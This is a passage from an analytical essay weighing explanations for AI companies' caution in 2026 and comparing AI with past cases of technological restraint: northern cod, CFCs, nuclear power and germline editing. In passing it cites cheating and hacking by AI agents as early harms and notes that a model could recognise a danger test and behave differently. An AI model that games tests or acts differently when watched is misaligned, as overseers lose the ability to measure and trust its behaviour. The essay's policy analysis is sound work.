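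Caution should also be measured against the danger. If a company doubles its safety work while its models become five times as dangerous, it is more careful than before but still not careful enough. The prediction would be wrong only if caution kept up with the danger. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report and the employees' doubts about the strongest models suggest that it has not.

Commercial advantage is one of at least three explanations for why the companies became more cautious in 2026. Scientific American notes that Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public. Warnings about a product's power can attract investors, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. Commercial advantage explains the companies' public statements better than it explains OpenAI's August pause in training, which was expensive and mostly invisible to customers.

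Public pressure is another possible explanation. The September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But OpenAI paused in August, before most of that political attention, and Anthropic announced its delay after the elections.

Stronger evidence of danger explains the August pause best, because the pause came directly after the hack and the tests of Astra. It is a less obvious explanation for Anthropic's delay, which no particular incident prompted. The three explanations can reinforce one another, since the incidents frightened the public as well as the companies.

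Sacks's dare was a reasonable test, and by late November Anthropic had partly met it by slowing down before any law required it to. The test would be more convincing if the delay had hurt the company enough for shareholders to notice. For example, a competitor might release a better model in January and start taking Anthropic's customers. Anthropic would be giving in to commercial pressure if it then began training on schedule with its security work unfinished, but commercial advantage would be a poor explanation if it waited.

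If companies were cautious even where nobody outside could see it, that would help to rule out public pressure as the reason. Evaluators inside the companies could check whether staff limit the use of new models in research even when they get no credit for it. Companies could also publish, before a delay begins, which test results would end or extend it. If the delays then followed those results rather than elections or share sales, evidence of danger would be the best explanation. A company that wanted rules only to keep out competitors would probably oppose a law that exempts small developers and restricts the largest ones most, so its lobbyists' position on such a bill in the new Congress would help show whether that was its motive.

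## Earlier technologies that were valuable and dangerous

Anthropic has postponed its next training run by about six weeks. Holding back a valuable technology for years would be much harder, and some people think it is impossible. Both they and their opponents cite history to support their views.

### Whether people can hold a technology back

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the strongest position, arguing in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled which technologies people will build. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear as soon as they become possible, often in several places at once. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on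 the same day in 1876.

Barnett and colleagues expect attempts to forgo AI to fail because they think it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They argue that the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning, are poor comparisons. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job. Human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so a generation without it is little evidence that countries can forgo AI. Nuclear weapons are a better test, in their view, because they have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues welcome the failure they predict, and their company sells automation.

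Simultaneous inventions such as the telephone show that stopping one inventor achieves little, but they don't show whether a ban would work, because nobody was trying to stop them. The failed bans that Barnett and colleagues list are more relevant. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. But Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and a delay may be enough. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasted only 16 months. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also rejects total determinism and thinks people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

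Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers economic forces "feebler than commonly thought". From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Valuable ideas can also stall when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The vaccine ban is better evidence about AI, because penicillin stalled through lack of interest, whereas AI companies are keen to develop AI.

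In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects cases in which governments and companies delayed or abandoned promising technologies. One is Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. By Maas's count, states also considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

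This weakens Barnett and colleagues' best example, but it is only partly reassuring about AI. Every country that gives up nuclear weapons makes nuclear war somewhat less likely. But if a single misaligned AI system past the danger threshold could kill everyone, nine developers, the same as the number of countries with nuclear weapons, would be far too many.

Maas has since extended the list to about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. Some had little to do with caution. Conflicts of interest ended work on French hovertrains, and cost helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is stricter and looks for cases in which somebody gave up substantial value because others would have been harmed.

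Maas does not yet think that restraint is the right strategy for AI, according to *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint, and lessons for AI*, another version of the essay. Maas also concedes that AI lacks several features that made earlier restraint easier, such as a long development period with no profitable uses along the way. AI developers earn money at each stage of development, whereas a nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies.

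### Northern cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is the closest match to a danger that lies past an unknown threshold. In the century before 1950 it yielded about 250,000 tonnes a year, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament. Powerful trawlers, many of them European, raised the catch to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but it fell to 139,000 tonnes in 1978. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977. As the stock seemed to recover, the government raised the quota to 266,000 tonnes, and a task force expected Canada's share alone to reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987.

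Fishermen in small boats near the shore saw trouble first. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, but the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000, so the total went up. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, a report commissioned by the inshore fishermen's association suggested that officials were overestimating the stock by more than 100%.

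Officials had relied partly on how many fish the boats caught for a given effort. Schrank and Roy (2013), in *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*, explain that this measure is not proportional to the size of the stock. Trawlers look for dense shoals, and those survived while the rest of the stock thinned out. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of research hauls with very little cod rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992. The share with a great deal of cod stayed at about 1.5% until 1992 and then fell to zero. Trawlers that could find the dense shoals could therefore have kept making good catches until those shoals were almost gone.

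In January 1989, government scientists advised cutting the northern cod quota to 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses", and boats, including foreign ones, caught 253,000. Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future* (2019) notes that scientists recommended 125,000 tonnes again for 1990. Boats caught 219,000. The excess over the two years was 222,000 tonnes, less than two years' catch at the advised level. By 1992 the spawning stock had fallen from about 400,000 tonnes to between 72,000 and 110,000. The government closed the fishery on 2 July that year. The closure was meant to last two years but lasted 32.

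In 1991, shortly before it closed, the fishery was still worth over 700 million Canadian dollars a year and supported about 31,000 jobs. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) reports that the closure put around 30,000 people out of work. The province's population fell by 11% between 1991 and 2006. Many of those who lost their jobs had also benefited from the high quotas, so external costs explain only part of the failure. Rivalry between countries is also only a partial explanation, because usually just 3% to 5% of the stock was outside Canadian waters. The Canadian government controlled most of the fishing and had its scientists' advice, but it still cut quotas too late.

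The advised cut might not have saved the cod, because scientists still disagree about how much overfishing and colder water each contributed to the collapse. The stock also eventually recovered, and in June the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the stock was in the healthy zone for the first time since the closure. The government has raised the quota from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 59,000, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*.

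The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had recommended holding the total catch, including recreational fishing, at 42,867 tonnes. It says the new quota has at least a 60% chance of keeping the stock in the healthy zone, so the government may be accepting up to a 40% chance that the stock won't stay there. Estimates of fishing pressure also differ. The government puts the harvest at 12% of the stock, while a scientist interviewed by Forward puts it at 5% to 7%.

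### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are neither poisonous nor flammable, and from the 1930s they replaced more dangerous chemicals in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. By the late 1980s the world was producing about a million tonnes a year. Producers and their customers benefited, but CFCs thinned the ozone layer, which raised the risk of skin cancer and cataracts for everyone, including people not yet born.

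The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, and the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans four years later. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They first agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs and later to end it, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere.

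Substitutes made it much easier and cheaper to phase out CFCs, but they were available partly because the prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop them. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new American rules seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

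The United States also expected to gain far more than it would spend. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, has used these figures to explain why the agreement succeeded. Trade restrictions on countries that stayed out and money for poorer members removed much of the remaining temptation to cheat.

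### Nuclear power

Nuclear power supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9% now. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 turned many voters against it. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and Germany in 2023. The decline also had economic causes. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, many of them before Three Mile Island, because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

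The fuels used instead of nuclear power have killed far more people than it has. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet in 2007 that European coal plants cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas plants about 3, and nuclear plants fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, and generating that much electricity from coal would cause about 200 deaths, mostly through air pollution. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009.

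These figures depend on uncertain estimates of how air pollution affects health, but the gap between coal and nuclear power is too large for that uncertainty to reverse the ranking. Using coal instead of nuclear power spared people near reactors a small risk but harmed people who breathed the smoke from coal plants. Voters could see an evacuated town on television, but deaths from air pollution are hard to tell apart from other deaths from heart or lung disease.

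The history of nuclear power is the best historical argument for continuing with AI, because it shows that caution can also cause deaths. But nuclear power's low death rate is measured over decades that include its worst accidents. AI's record so far includes no failure by a system past the danger threshold.

### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting person can pass the changes on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey, Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly allowed it. Grace finds it notable that countries have held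 back without an agreement between them.

The medical benefit lost so far by not editing embryos is probably small, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a recessive gene, an embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the disease. With four embryos, the chance that all are affected is 1 in 256. Editing is needed mainly when every embryo would be affected, for example because both parents have cystic fibrosis, and such couples are rare.

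The gain could become much larger. Visscher and colleagues calculated in Nature in 2025 that editing several genes at once might greatly reduce the risk of common conditions such as heart disease and Alzheimer's. Their calculation assumes doctors know which genetic variants to change and can do so without causing other harm. Even then, most of the benefit would come decades later, when the edited children reached middle age. They and their descendants would bear most of the risk without having agreed to it.

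Germline editing therefore fits Barnett and colleagues' explanation for cloning. Countries have resisted a technology that offered them little in the near future, so their resistance is weaker evidence of self-control than it first appears.

### How AI compares

| | Northern cod | CFCs | Nuclear power | Germline editing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gain | Over C$700 million a year | Small once substitutes existed | Large | Small so far | Large, perhaps enormous |
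| Substitutes | None ready in 1992 | Good ones within about a decade | Coal, gas and later renewables | Embryo testing for most couples | Present models and narrow AI, for some uses |
| Early harm | Visible inshore, hidden offshore | Ozone hole | Rare, frightening accidents | One scandal | Cheating and hacking by AI agents |
| Number of actors | One main regulator | A few large producers | Each government separately | Many clinics and regulators | A few companies, two leading states |
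| Reversibility | Stock recovered in about 30 years | Ozone layer recovering over decades | Mostly, outside contaminated land | Doctors can stop, but edits pass to descendants | None after a catastrophic transition |

The size of the gain from a technology matters less than how much better it is than the next best option. People could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators because there were substitutes. Whether AI is similar depends on what stronger systems would add. In the scenarios based on the model by Korinek and colleagues, present AI systems are a good substitute for stronger ones if change is modest and a poor one if it is extreme. A firm limit on general systems might push companies towards narrow ones for medicine and science, much as the threat of regulation revived DuPont's search for CFC substitutes. A government that wants a military advantage over its rivals has no such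 substitute.

Crab and shrimp replaced cod in Newfoundland, though nobody had planned it, and the fishery became more valuable than before the closure, with fewer workers. In 2025 the province sold $708 million of snow crab and $62 million of northern cod. People may therefore overestimate the cost of a halt when they can't yet see what would replace what they give up.

The AI incidents of 2026 gave people an early warning, and OpenAI paused some training because of them. But incidents may become rarer as models improve, even if the danger grows. This makes AI unlike the ozone hole, because ozone loss could be measured directly and would have become steadily worse with more CFCs. AI is more like the cod fishery, where good catches offshore hid the decline in cod. Tests for dangerous abilities are the nearest equivalent to the research surveys that counted fish, but a model could recognise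 a test and behave differently.

AI has few leading developers, and they depend on a few chipmakers, so an agreement should be easier to monitor, as it was with CFCs. If the companies are in a trust game, confidence in one another might be enough. But the cod fishery failed even though one government was largely in charge, so solving competition would not guarantee caution. An AI regulator would also hear regularly about jobs and investment, but would have only uncertain estimates of the danger to weigh against them.

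The comparison fails most seriously on reversibility, because nobody could correct the mistake after a catastrophic transition. Canada could close its fishery after the collapse and wait for the fish to return, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. A country that wrongly gave up nuclear power can build new reactors, though it can't bring back the people who died from air pollution in the meantime.

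Barnett and colleagues can fairly point out that, among these cases, restraint worked best where substitutes were good or the gains were slow to arrive. Where people depended on the income and had nothing to replace it, they stopped only after the collapse. But four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and in 1989 the Canadian government could realistically have accepted the lower quota and compensated the workers, as it had to do three years later anyway.

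### The value nobody recorded

These cases are also a biased sample. Maas points out that technologies nobody built tend to get little attention, while failed attempts at arms control are famous. People are therefore likely to underestimate how often restraint has succeeded. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when it was abandoned for other reasons.

The same lack of records makes it hard to measure the benefits lost through restraint. Researchers can estimate what a country loses by giving up nuclear power because many countries kept it, so they know what reactors produce and how often they fail. Nobody can do the same for a technology that every country abandoned early. If researchers had never returned to Fleming's mould, historians would not now attribute millions of deaths to the lack of penicillin.

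Even the harm done by the ban on strep A vaccine trials is a guess. If the ban delayed a vaccine by ten years, and that vaccine would have prevented a tenth of strep A deaths, then 500,000 people died who would otherwise have lived. If no vaccine would have worked, the ban caused no deaths. Past cases of successful restraint may therefore seem to have done little harm only because nobody knows how much they did, and the same uncertainty would apply to a permanent halt to AI.

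The historical record also cannot include a technology that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write about it. Historians can study only technologies that did less damage, including those that killed thousands of people or nearly started a nuclear war. Humanity's survival of every earlier invention is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it will survive the next one.
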